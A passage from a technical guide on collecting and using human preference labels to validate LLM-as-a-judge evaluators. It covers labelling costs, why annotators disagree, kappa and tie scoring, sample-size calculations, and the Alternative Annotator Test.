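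Mercor sent her its next offer on a Sunday evening, and an introductory call was due to start 45 minutes after she signed. Her task was to judge real chatbot conversations on criteria such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. She kept working until she had to sleep because she was afraid that this project would disappear too.

One worker's story can't show how common this is. But it should concern anyone buying labels, both for the workers' sake and because an exhausted person probably won't read two long answers carefully. *MRMR* recommended that annotators do no more than ten questions a day.

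Buyers can ask vendors about their policies on annotators' pay and working conditions. Scale AI told Nvidia's researchers that it sets pay by project, skill and local living costs, shows the rate on its platform and has an anonymous hotline for complaints. Translated pays at least the local minimum wage and limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for tasks. Wang and colleagues report these policies but not what the annotators earned.

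### Buying through a vendor

Large AI developers usually buy preference data on contract. Lambert describes a small contract that costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions. They use the early batches to correct misunderstandings, and the buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the buyer's model.

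The process often goes less smoothly. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a buyer can't easily postpone a delivery if its model isn't ready. Vendors also tend to favour famous customers and those with large budgets. Lambert also writes that some vendors failed to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

Contracts of this size are for training models. At $1 to $10 per label, $500,000 buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels, far more than a team normally needs to choose an evaluator's prompt. A marketplace or a few directly hired specialists will usually be enough. A team that needs a vendor should ask for a small paid trial and put the terms for replacing bad labels in the contract.

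### Working out the budget

The basic formula is:

**cost = comparisons × labels per comparison × minutes per label ÷ 60 × hourly rate × (1 + overhead)**

Overhead covers fees on top of the annotators' pay. In the TikTok study, Prolific's fee came to £77.92 on £234 of pay, or 33%, so 30% is a reasonable starting point for direct recruitment. Here are two illustrative budgets for the same number of labels:

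| | Crowd workers, everyday questions | Specialists, difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 500 | 500 |
| Labels per comparison | 3 | 3 |
| Minutes per label | 2.5 | 10 |
| Paid hours | 62.5 | 250 |
| Hourly rate | $21 | $100 |
| Annotators' pay | $1,312.50 | $25,000 |
| Total with 30% overhead | about $1,700 | $32,500 |
| Cost per label | $1.14 | $21.67 |

At less than a cent each, 1,500 verdicts from a language model would cost under $15.

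The formula holds only if the team keeps every label. To allow for discarded labels, the team can divide the total by the share it expects to keep. If it throws out half, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer2, the crowd-worker budget doubles to about $3,400. Adding extra annotators only for disputed items would raise the budget much less, from about $1,700 to $1,940 at HelpSteer2's average of 3.41 labels per item.

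These bills also exclude the staff time needed to write the guidelines, set up the labelling page, answer annotators' questions and read the disagreements. If this takes one employee 40 hours at $100 an hour, it adds $4,000, which is more than twice the crowd workers' bill but about an eighth of the specialists'. For simple questions, a team may therefore save more by reusing existing guidelines than by finding cheaper annotators.

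Delay is harder to price. Ten crowd workers could finish 62.5 hours of labelling in about a day. Ten specialists who each label ten comparisons a day, the limit *MRMR* recommended, would need 15 working days, and finding them could easily take longer than that. By then the team may have changed its chatbot, so the labelled answers would come from an old version.

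## How far human preferences can serve as ground truth

Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a team has to decide how far to trust their labels. More labels or better annotators will help if the disagreement comes from carelessness, but if annotators simply have different preferences, more labels will only measure the split more precisely.

### Why annotators disagree

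*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studies the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including comparisons that Nvidia left out of the HelpSteer2 release because annotators disagreed so much. It counts a comparison as split if annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons were split, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were.

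The researchers then read samples of the split comparisons and noted what could have caused each disagreement. These were the main causes:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one or act as one? |
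| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | A mistake that some annotators miss or don't mind |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | A plain refusal or one that corrects the user |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that over 75% of the disagreements reflected factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and that most were not annotator mistakes.

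That may be too generous to the annotators. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. If someone clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short answer, the result would look like a disagreement about length. A team can check for this by having annotators repeat a few of their comparisons some days later. Those who reverse their own choices are careless or nearly indifferent, while those who repeat them but differ from their colleagues probably have different tastes.

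Gaps in annotation guidelines also cause disagreement. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked three annotators whether edits to a scientific sentence made it claim more. The guidelines didn't cover edits that only added a short explanation of a term. One annotator said that 32 of 46 such edits made the sentence claim more, while the other two almost never did. The three agreed well on most other edits.

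Annotators who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer are harder to spot. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers look for errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The workers passed more than 97% of the attention checks, in which they saw an answer written for a different prompt. They also agreed reasonably well with one another about factual errors. But in a similar follow-up experiment, workers found factual errors in only 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of a sample they checked carefully.

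Workers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They were paid 60p per pair and earned a median of just over £13 an hour, so they seem to have typically spent less than three minutes on two answers and a list of possible errors. Attention checks can catch workers who aren't reading, but they can't show whether anyone verified the facts.

### When both verdicts are acceptable

Sometimes a single annotator finds two verdicts equally defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of labelling comments as toxic or not. A comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but an annotator who accepts both readings still has to choose yes or no. An evaluator that also accepts both may usually choose the other option, which the team will count as a disagreement.

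If 70% of annotators choose A over B, it may be that 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or that everyone finds both acceptable and picks A seven times out of ten. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't distinguish such cases, however many labels a team collects, unless the instructions specify what to do when both options fit.

This can change which evaluator looks best. In one toxicity test with eight models, Mistral Small ranked seventh when the researchers compared it with forced choices, but first when they compared it with the sets of ratings that people would have accepted. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 tasks and nine models, and reports that the usual method can pick an evaluator that performs up to 31% worse than the best alternative.

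But the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often people who chose one option would also have accepted the other, and they repeated the analysis under a range of assumptions. The 31% therefore comes from a simulation, and real losses could be much smaller.

The simplest remedy is to offer a tie and explain exactly when to use it. Alternatively, annotators can mark every verdict they find acceptable, which takes more thought and probably more time. A team with old forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of label for a small subset and use them to adjust the rest. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough for most of the benefit.

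### The human ceiling

Noisy labels lower every evaluator's score, and they also make good and bad evaluators look more alike. Suppose each comparison has one better answer. An annotator picks it with probability *q* and an evaluator with probability *a*. The two agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

**agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)**

With *q* = 0.75, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time agrees with 0.675 + 0.025 = 70% of the labels. One that is right 80% of the time agrees with 0.60 + 0.05 = 65%. The ten-point gap in accuracy becomes a five-point gap in agreement. The formula multiplies any gap in accuracy by 2*q* − 1, which is 0.5 here.

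In this case, even a perfect evaluator would agree with single human labels only 75% of the time, so 70% agreement is five points below the maximum.

Taking the majority of several labels raises the ceiling and widens the gap:

| Labels per comparison | Majority is right | 90% evaluator scores | 80% evaluator scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 84.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% | 6.9 points |
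| 5 | 89.6% | 81.7% | 73.8% | 7.9 points |

The first two extra labels on a comparison add more than the next two. Whether they are more useful than labels on new comparisons depends on the sample size.

A team can estimate *q* from how often two annotators agree. Under the same assumptions, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites 66% agreement for AlpacaFarm, which gives a *q* of about 78%.

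This estimate is too high if some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose annotators all agree on half the comparisons and split evenly on the rest. Two annotators will then match 75% of the time, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But no evaluator can match more than half the labels on the evenly split comparisons, so the real ceiling is 75%. Averaging the size of the majority on each comparison doesn't fix the estimate unless each comparison has many labels, because three votes always produce at least a two-to-one majority, even if everyone is guessing. A team should treat its ceiling as a rough figure and not try to tune its evaluator right up to it.

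### Errors that people and evaluators share

The formula does not hold if the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the annotators. If *w* is the probability that both are wrong about the same comparison, agreement is *a* + *q* − 1 + 2*w*, whether or not the errors are independent.

If an evaluator is right 80% of the time, annotators are right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% of comparisons and they agree on 65%. If a shared bias toward long answers raises that 5% to 8% without changing either accuracy, agreement rises to 71%. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors would agree with the annotators on only 70% of comparisons, so a team selecting for agreement would choose the worse evaluator. An evaluator that made exactly the same mistakes as the annotators would reach 100% agreement while being wrong a quarter of the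 time.

Extra labels don't solve this. If most annotators share a bias, a larger majority will only reproduce it more reliably.

Length is the best-known example, and it was already visible in AlpacaEval's labels. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. But Zhang and colleagues' results show that individuals differ a lot, so a preference for length is partly a bias and partly a matter of taste, since some readers do want longer answers.

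A confident tone is more worrying because it can hide errors. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and did not show annotators these instructions. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

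The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, missing about nine in ten of them. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). Good answers may sound more assertive, but an evaluator tuned on such ratings could easily learn to reward the tone itself.

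Lambert adds two other biases. The opening words of an answer can have too much influence, and people tend to prefer answers that flatter or agree with them. A short program can measure length and formatting, but flattery is harder to catch because annotation guidelines rarely mention it.

Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. The original RewardBench's designers tried to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of the benchmark's pairs, so an evaluator can raise its score by favouring shorter answers. RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, handles this better by including every pair in three levels of style. A program given only the surface features of RM-Bench's answers was right 54.7% of the time, not much better than chance.

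### Agreeing without noticing what matters

An evaluator can agree closely with human labels without detecting the quality those labels are supposed to measure, such as accuracy or helpfulness. Researchers call this a problem of *construct validity*, where the *construct* is that quality.

Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features of answers, such as length, punctuation, formatting and hedging words, without giving them the answers' meaning. These predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so an evaluator could match about two thirds of the votes without checking any facts. This doesn't prove that the voters judged by appearance, because MT-Bench compares very strong models with very weak ones, and surface features may reveal which model wrote an answer.

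Chen and colleagues propose reporting *validation power*, which is the human ceiling minus the score of the best surface-only predictor, with the scores corrected for chance agreement. In uncorrected percentages, if a set has a ceiling of 75% and the predictor scores 67%, a careful evaluator can outscore the predictor by at most eight points. If the ceiling and the predictor's score are almost equal, we can learn little about an evaluator even from very high agreement.

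They then directly tested how well seven language models judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A valid evaluator should keep its verdict if an edit changes only the wording or layout, and change it if an edit alters the claim. For instance, "The method may improve performance in this basin" claims much less than a version that says "all basins" or "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Three people labelled all 478 edits, and the researchers used only those where the majority confirmed the intended effect.

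The researchers set each model's threshold so that the model kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the models kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but detected only 31.9% of the edits that changed the claim. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1%. Widening a claim with a stronger quantifier, such as "all", was among the easiest changes to detect, at 44.5%. Removing a hedge, such as "may", was the hardest, at 21.0%.

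The models were mostly small and cheap, and stronger ones may do much better. Exaggeration in scientific claims is also a narrow subject. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the models that missed these changes agreed closely with preference labels. But the experiment shows that stability and sensitivity are different, and most checks for evaluator bias measure only stability.

A team can run the same kind of test on its own material. For a bank's chatbot, it could take 50 good answers and make two altered copies of each, one with different formatting and one with a wrong fee. The evaluator should rate the first copy equal to the original and the second worse. People should check the edits, since a language model that writes or approves them may have the same blind spots as the evaluator.

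### Standards that change during grading

Even one careful person's labels can be inconsistent because people work out what they want as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners build evaluators for a task in which a language model extracted names from 100 tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most were. Another couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

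Several people went back to change earlier grades. One person instead marked an output as bad twice only to match previous grades, which made the labels more consistent but less accurate as a record of what that person thought.

The participants graded single outputs and wrote their own criteria. Drift may be weaker when annotators compare two answers under fixed guidelines, but it probably doesn't disappear. If it affects the labels, an answer might lose a comparison because of a fault that the same annotator accepts a few days later. The evaluator can't match both labels, and someone editing its prompt might invent a rule to explain the difference.

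One of Shankar's participants suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which is a good minimum. The team should then write down its standard and discard or redo the practice labels before starting on the tuning and held-out sets. Mixing old and new comparisons in random order also helps, because drift will otherwise look like a difference between early and late batches. If the standard changes later, the team has to relabel the affected comparisons in both sets so that it tunes and tests the evaluator against the same standard.

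### When the base model is more accurate than the annotators

If the evaluator is more accurate than the annotators, tuning it to match their labels can make it worse. With *a* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.75, the formula for agreement implies that the evaluator and the label differ on 30 of every 100 comparisons. The evaluator is right on 22.5 of these and the annotator on 7.5. If a team edits the prompt to remove all these disagreements, three out of four changes will replace a correct judgment with a wrong one.

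This situation is plausible wherever answers need checking, given how many factual errors the crowd workers missed. Feng and colleagues also found that a model could be more consistent than people. They had 20 graduate students judge pairs of answers, showing each pair to one student in one order and to another in the reverse order. The two students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted on 7.2% and 25.0%.

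That comparison favours the model, since two students can have different tastes while the model is compared only with itself. The students also judged only 50 of the 650 questions. A consistent evaluator isn't necessarily accurate, since a rule that always chose the longer answer would also be consistent.

To find out whether the evaluator or the annotators are right, a team can give a specialist perhaps 50 cases where they disagree, without revealing which verdict came from the evaluator. The specialist should check facts against sources and run any code. The sample should also include some cases where the evaluator and the annotators agreed, the only way to find errors they share.

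If the specialist mostly agrees with the evaluator, the team should stop tuning on those labels. It can replace them with checked answers for that type of question, or leave the prompt unchanged. If the specialist mostly agrees with the annotators, the team can go ahead with tuning.

None of this applies to pure taste. If users prefer short, friendly replies, a base model can't be more correct than they are about what they like, though it can predict the majority's preference better than one annotator can.

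### Choosing the target

When a comparison has several human labels, a team can tune the evaluator to match the majority vote, the distribution of votes or an expert's decision.

The majority vote is easy to calculate and explain, and it removes a good deal of random error. It suits a team that has to ship one version of a chatbot and wants the one most people prefer. But it records a two-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one, so tuning on it doesn't teach the evaluator to be less certain about divisive answers.

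Zhang and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence. On MultiPref, an evaluator with a widely used prompt declared a winner in 73.8% of the comparisons where people were split and 73.1% of those where they agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2 the difference was small, 57.3% against 64.6%. They also picked the 50 most divisive prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, models differed over whether to comply with or refuse a request, and WildBench's evaluator always preferred the answer that complied. In six unclear prompts, one model asked the user to clarify, as a developer might reasonably want, but it lost five times.

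Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That makes sense for a public ranking of models, but a product team should be more careful, because a large share of its users' requests may be unclear.

Keeping the distribution of votes preserves information about how much annotators disagree. If three of four annotators prefer answer A, the target is 0.75. A team can run the evaluator ten times and count how often it picks A. If it picks A seven times, its squared error is (0.75 − 0.70)² = 0.0025. An evaluator that always picks A matches the majority but has a squared error of 0.0625.

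The split of human votes is probably the best target where people's tastes really differ, but estimating it takes more labels. Three or four votes give only a crude estimate of how a larger group would split, and careless votes look the same as sincere ones. An evaluator's judgments may also vary between runs for reasons unrelated to human taste, such as the order of the answers.

Expert adjudication is the best choice for facts, code and safety rules, where a popular answer can be wrong. But it is expensive, and experts have biases too. Hosking and colleagues acknowledged that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. An expert's opinion on style deserves no more weight than anyone else's, unless the product is for experts.

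Many teams will need more than one target. For the bank's chatbot, a specialist should decide whether an answer gives the right overdraft fee, and a wrong answer should lose however pleasant it sounds. If both answers are correct, customers' votes can decide between them, with an even split counted as a tie.

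## Measuring agreement and deciding how many labels are enough

A team that has labels can quickly calculate its evaluator's agreement with them, but will find it harder to tell whether 70% agreement is good, or whether another 400 labels would have given 65%.

### Agreement and kappa

Suppose a bank compares its new chatbot with the old one on 200 questions. A person and the evaluator each pick a winner every time, with no ties allowed:

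| | Person prefers new | Person prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator prefers new | 95 | 35 | 130 |
| Evaluator prefers old | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The two agree on 95 + 45 = 140 comparisons, so raw agreement is 70%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If the evaluator picked the new chatbot at random 65% of the time and the person did so 60% of the time, both would pick it in 0.65 × 0.60 = 39% of comparisons and both would pick the old one in 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%. Chance agreement is therefore 53%.

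*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the evaluator covers:

**kappa = (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)**

Here it is (0.70 − 0.53) ÷ 0.47 = 0.36. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa depends on how the team codes the verdicts. If it records "first answer" and "second answer" instead of "new" and "old", and the order was random, both judges will pick each position about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40. Kappa is then twice the agreement minus one, so ranking evaluators by kappa or by agreement gives the same order. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed on 72.1% of their picks, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.421.

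In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 evaluators on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They warn that raw agreement systematically overstates how well evaluators can tell good answers from bad, because unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for chance.

Kappa is most useful when one verdict is rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could find faulty items in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs. The models agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a program that approved everything would have scored 94.5%. The models found 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

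Kappa also becomes unstable when a verdict is rare. Suppose an evaluator and a person each mark 3 of 100 answers as unsafe, and 2 of those answers are the same. Agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.66. If the person instead marks one of those 2 as safe, agreement only drops to 97%, but kappa falls to 0.39. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns of the same problem with samples of 100 texts.

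The best solution is to publish the counts for each combination of verdicts. *CheckerBench* (2026) does this for an evaluator that gives pass or fail verdicts on programming work. In one set of 100 items, the evaluator's verdict and the human majority's were both yes on 21 and both no on 74, and they differed on 5. Readers can calculate from the full table that chance agreement was 64% and kappa was 0.86.

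### What ties do to the figure

Allowing ties as a third verdict lowers the expected score for random guessing from 50% to about 33%. When ties are allowed, a score of 60% is therefore about 27 points above random guessing, rather than 10.

Zheng and colleagues report two agreement figures for GPT-4, 66% with ties and 85% without. Chance agreement doesn't explain the gap, because correcting for guessing leaves the figures about as far apart: (0.66 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67 = 0.49 with ties and (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.70 without. A likelier reason is that dropping ties removes many of the hardest comparisons.

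There are several ways to score ties, and they can give very different results. Take 100 comparisons with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 55 |
| Opposite winners | 15 |
| Both call a tie | 5 |
| Person calls a tie, evaluator picks a winner | 15 |
| Evaluator calls a tie, person picks a winner | 10 |

If a tie counts as a third verdict, agreement is 60%. If the team gives half a point when only one side calls a tie, agreement is 72.5%. If the team drops every comparison with a tie, agreement is 55 out of 70, or 79%. Any of these rules is acceptable, but a team must use the same one for every evaluator it compares. Dropping ties is the riskiest choice because an evaluator can raise its score by calling ties on uncertain comparisons, and each evaluator is then scored on a different set of comparisons.

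### Agreement and correlation

Some evaluators give each answer a score instead of picking a winner. Researchers often check these evaluators with a *correlation*, which measures whether their scores rise and fall with people's. An evaluator's scores can correlate perfectly with people's and still be too low for every answer.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Three experts and 54 language models scored 1,994 chatbot answers against a reference answer, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. For 36 models, the correlation with the experts' average score was at least 0.80, which the researchers counted as very strong. They then compared each model's kappa with the kappas between the experts, which averaged 0.801. Only 27 models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better.

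The exact number is somewhat arbitrary. A model counted as "human-like" if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average, and with three experts, that standard deviation was calculated from only three human kappas. A limit of half a standard deviation would have put 18 models in the top tier, and a limit of 1.96 standard deviations would have put 33 there.

Harshness matters less if a team only compares answers, because an evaluator that takes 0.3 points off every score still ranks them in the same order. Harshness becomes a problem when the team sets a pass mark, such as shipping only answers that score 0.8 or more.

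### Why an evaluator can rank models well and still be wrong a lot

Many teams care less about single comparisons than about which model is best overall. *System-level rank correlation* measures this. The team ranks several models by their win rates according to people, ranks them again according to the evaluator, and compares the two lists. With Spearman's formula, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *m* is the number of models:

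**rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*m*(*m*² − 1))**

If an evaluator ranks five models and swaps the second and third, the squared rank differences sum to 1 + 1 = 2, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

An evaluator can do well on this measure because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose people prefer a new model to the old one 60% of the time, and the evaluator matches them on 70% of comparisons, whichever model they prefer. It will pick the new model in 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 54% of comparisons. The new model's margin over 50% shrinks from ten points to four, but it still comes out ahead. Over 2,000 comparisons, the standard error of that 54% is about 1.1 points, so the margin is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, a blog post by the software vendor TensorZero,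 relies on the same distinction between single verdicts and overall results.

The errors don't cancel out if they favour one model. An evaluator that gives longer answers higher scores will help the wordier model on every question, and running more questions will make the team more confident in the wrong ranking. This is probably why the longer-answer rule in the AlpacaEval table ranked models so badly.

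Rank correlation is a weak guide for tuning, though. Most teams have human win rates for only a handful of models, so two quite different evaluators may produce the same ranking, especially if the models differ a lot in quality. A team should tune on agreement and then check separately that the evaluator's errors don't consistently help one model.

### How precise is an agreement figure?

The standard error of an agreement figure *p* measured on *n* independent comparisons is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. At 70% agreement:

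| Labelled comparisons | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.2 points |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many labels. With 100 labels, a team can tell a useful evaluator from random guessing, but not a good evaluator from a mediocre one. Teams working on old programming languages such as COBOL may have to manage with few labels because experts are scarce. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check evaluators in that situation.

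The sample size in the formula is the number of comparisons, not the number of labels. Labels from three people on each of 100 comparisons give less information than 300 labels on separate comparisons, because an evaluator that misjudges a pair will often disagree with all three people. If the correlation between the outcomes for two labels on the same comparison is 0.3, the 300 labels give about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 188 independent ones.

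The same applies to several comparisons from one conversation, or to SummEval's 120 pairs per article. A simple way to handle this is a *bootstrap*. The team draws whole conversations or articles at random, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with, and calculates agreement on that sample. It repeats this a thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results.

### Comparing two evaluators

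A team choosing between two evaluators needs to know the difference between their scores more than the scores themselves. Testing both on the same comparisons gives a much more precise estimate of that difference, which depends only on the comparisons that exactly one evaluator gets right.

Let *d* be the share of comparisons where exactly one evaluator matches the label, and *δ* the true difference in agreement. The number of comparisons needed to detect *δ* is:

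***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *δ*²) ÷ *δ*²**

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If *d* is 20% and *δ* is 3 points, *n* = 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0009) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,700. If the team tested each evaluator on a separate set, it would need about 3,500 comparisons for each.

| True difference | *d* = 10% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 30% |
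|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |

A team can estimate *d* before buying any labels. If there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one evaluator is right whenever the two disagree, so the team can run both on a few hundred unlabelled comparisons and count how often they disagree. These disagreements also suggest which comparisons to label first.

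These numbers are large compared with the label sets teams usually have. In the AlpacaEval table, the winning GPT-4 prompt beat the plain one by 2.3 points on about 650 comparisons. If *d* was 20%, the 95% interval for that difference is about −1 to +6 points. The winning prompt is probably better, but there are too few labels to confirm it.

If noisy labels shrink a ten-point gap to five points, as in the last section's example, detecting the gap takes about four times as many comparisons.

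The team should fix the number of labels in advance. If it keeps buying batches of labels and stops as soon as one evaluator is significantly ahead, it will declare a winner far more than 5% of the time when the two are equally good. If 1,700 labels cost more than a three-point improvement is worth, it makes sense to pick the cheaper evaluator.

### Why the winning prompt looks too good

Suppose a team writes 80 prompts, each with a true agreement of 70%, and scores them on the same 400 labels. The standard error is 2.3 points, so some prompts will score 67% and others 73% by chance. The highest of 80 independent results will be about 2.4 standard errors, or 5.5 points, above the average. The team will believe it has found a prompt with 75.5% agreement, but that prompt's true agreement is still 70%.

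Real prompts for the same base model make many of the same mistakes, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces how much the winner's score is inflated. The winner will look about 3.8 points too good if each pair of prompts differs in correctness on 20% of comparisons, and about 2.7 points too good at 10%. Testing fewer prompts also helps, but the best of ten independent prompts would still look 3.5 points too good.

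If some prompts really are better than others, the highest-scoring prompt will usually be one of the better ones, but its score will still be too high. The held-out set gives a fair estimate only the first time it is used. If the team then changes the prompt and tests it on the held-out set again, that set gradually becomes a second tuning set, and its scores also become too high.

The held-out set is mainly for comparing the winning prompt with the one the team would otherwise have used. With 400 held-out comparisons and *d* at 20%, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 6.2 points. Smaller improvements will often go unnoticed. A team that expects a small gain should put more of its labels in the held-out set, or accept that it won't know for sure whether tuning helped.

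With only 200 or 300 labels, a fixed split leaves too few for tuning or testing. The team can instead use *cross-validation*, which divides the comparisons into five parts, tunes on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test once. All the labels then contribute to the final figure. But the five rounds may produce five different prompts, so the figure estimates how well the tuning method works, not how well one particular prompt scores. The team must also repeat the whole process in each round, including any prompt editing by hand, which is hard to do honestly once someone has read all the comparisons.

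### How many comparisons need several annotators?

When choosing between evaluators, the best use of money is usually to buy one label for each of many comparisons. In the last section's example, taking the majority of three labels instead of one widened the gap between two evaluators from 5.0 to 6.9 points. That nearly halves the number of comparisons needed, but each comparison takes three labels, so the total number of labels rises by about 60%.

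The team still needs some comparisons labeled by more than one person to estimate how often people agree with each other, and with too few of them the estimate is almost useless. Suppose two annotators agree on 75% of the comparisons they share. With 30 shared comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly 60% to 90%, and the formula for the human ceiling then gives a ceiling between 72% and 95%. An evaluator with 70% agreement could be 2 points below the ceiling or 25. With 100 shared comparisons, the ceiling lies between about 79% and 91%.

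Raters can share some items and split the rest, as in *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about intelligence reports. Three analysts each rated about 150 items, of which 100 were the same for everyone and about 50 were their own. This gave 250 different items for about 450 ratings. The shared items also showed that one analyst was consistently stricter than the others, which the researchers could not have learned from separate items.

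The shared comparisons should be a random sample. Choosing items because annotators disagreed on them automatically lowers the annotators' agreement, which makes the evaluator look good by comparison. This problem arises when extra labels are collected only for disputed items, or when the evaluator's results on those items are reported separately. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) checked this by treating each human rater in turn as the evaluator. On items chosen for disagreement, even a human could appear to have an advantage over other humans.

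The team also has to compare the evaluator's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with one another. The majority label is less noisy than any one person's, so an evaluator scored against it can seem to outperform people when it doesn't. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an evaluator rated 168 images. The evaluator's kappa was 0.73 against the majority of the four, but only 0.53 to 0.58 against individuals, about the same as the average of 0.53 between pairs of people. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), the evaluator agreed with individuals slightly less than they agreed with one another. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.57 to 0.61 against each of three annotators, who scored 0.64 to 0.68 against one another.

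Who the annotators are can matter more than how many there are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared evaluators with a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowd workers. The evaluators' correlation with the experts ranged from 0.13 to 0.55, but their correlation with the crowd workers was never above 0.06. A team with only the crowd workers' ratings would have concluded that all the evaluators were equally bad.

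### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these measures tells a team whether its evaluator is good enough to take over from people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that gives a yes or no answer. The idea is to check whether the evaluator predicts the other annotators' labels about as well as one of the annotators does. For comparisons, it works like this:

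1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 comparisons, and the evaluator judges them too.
2. The team sets one annotator aside. For each comparison, it counts how many of the remaining annotators agree with the evaluator and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. It calculates how often the evaluator did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the evaluator. Draws count for both.
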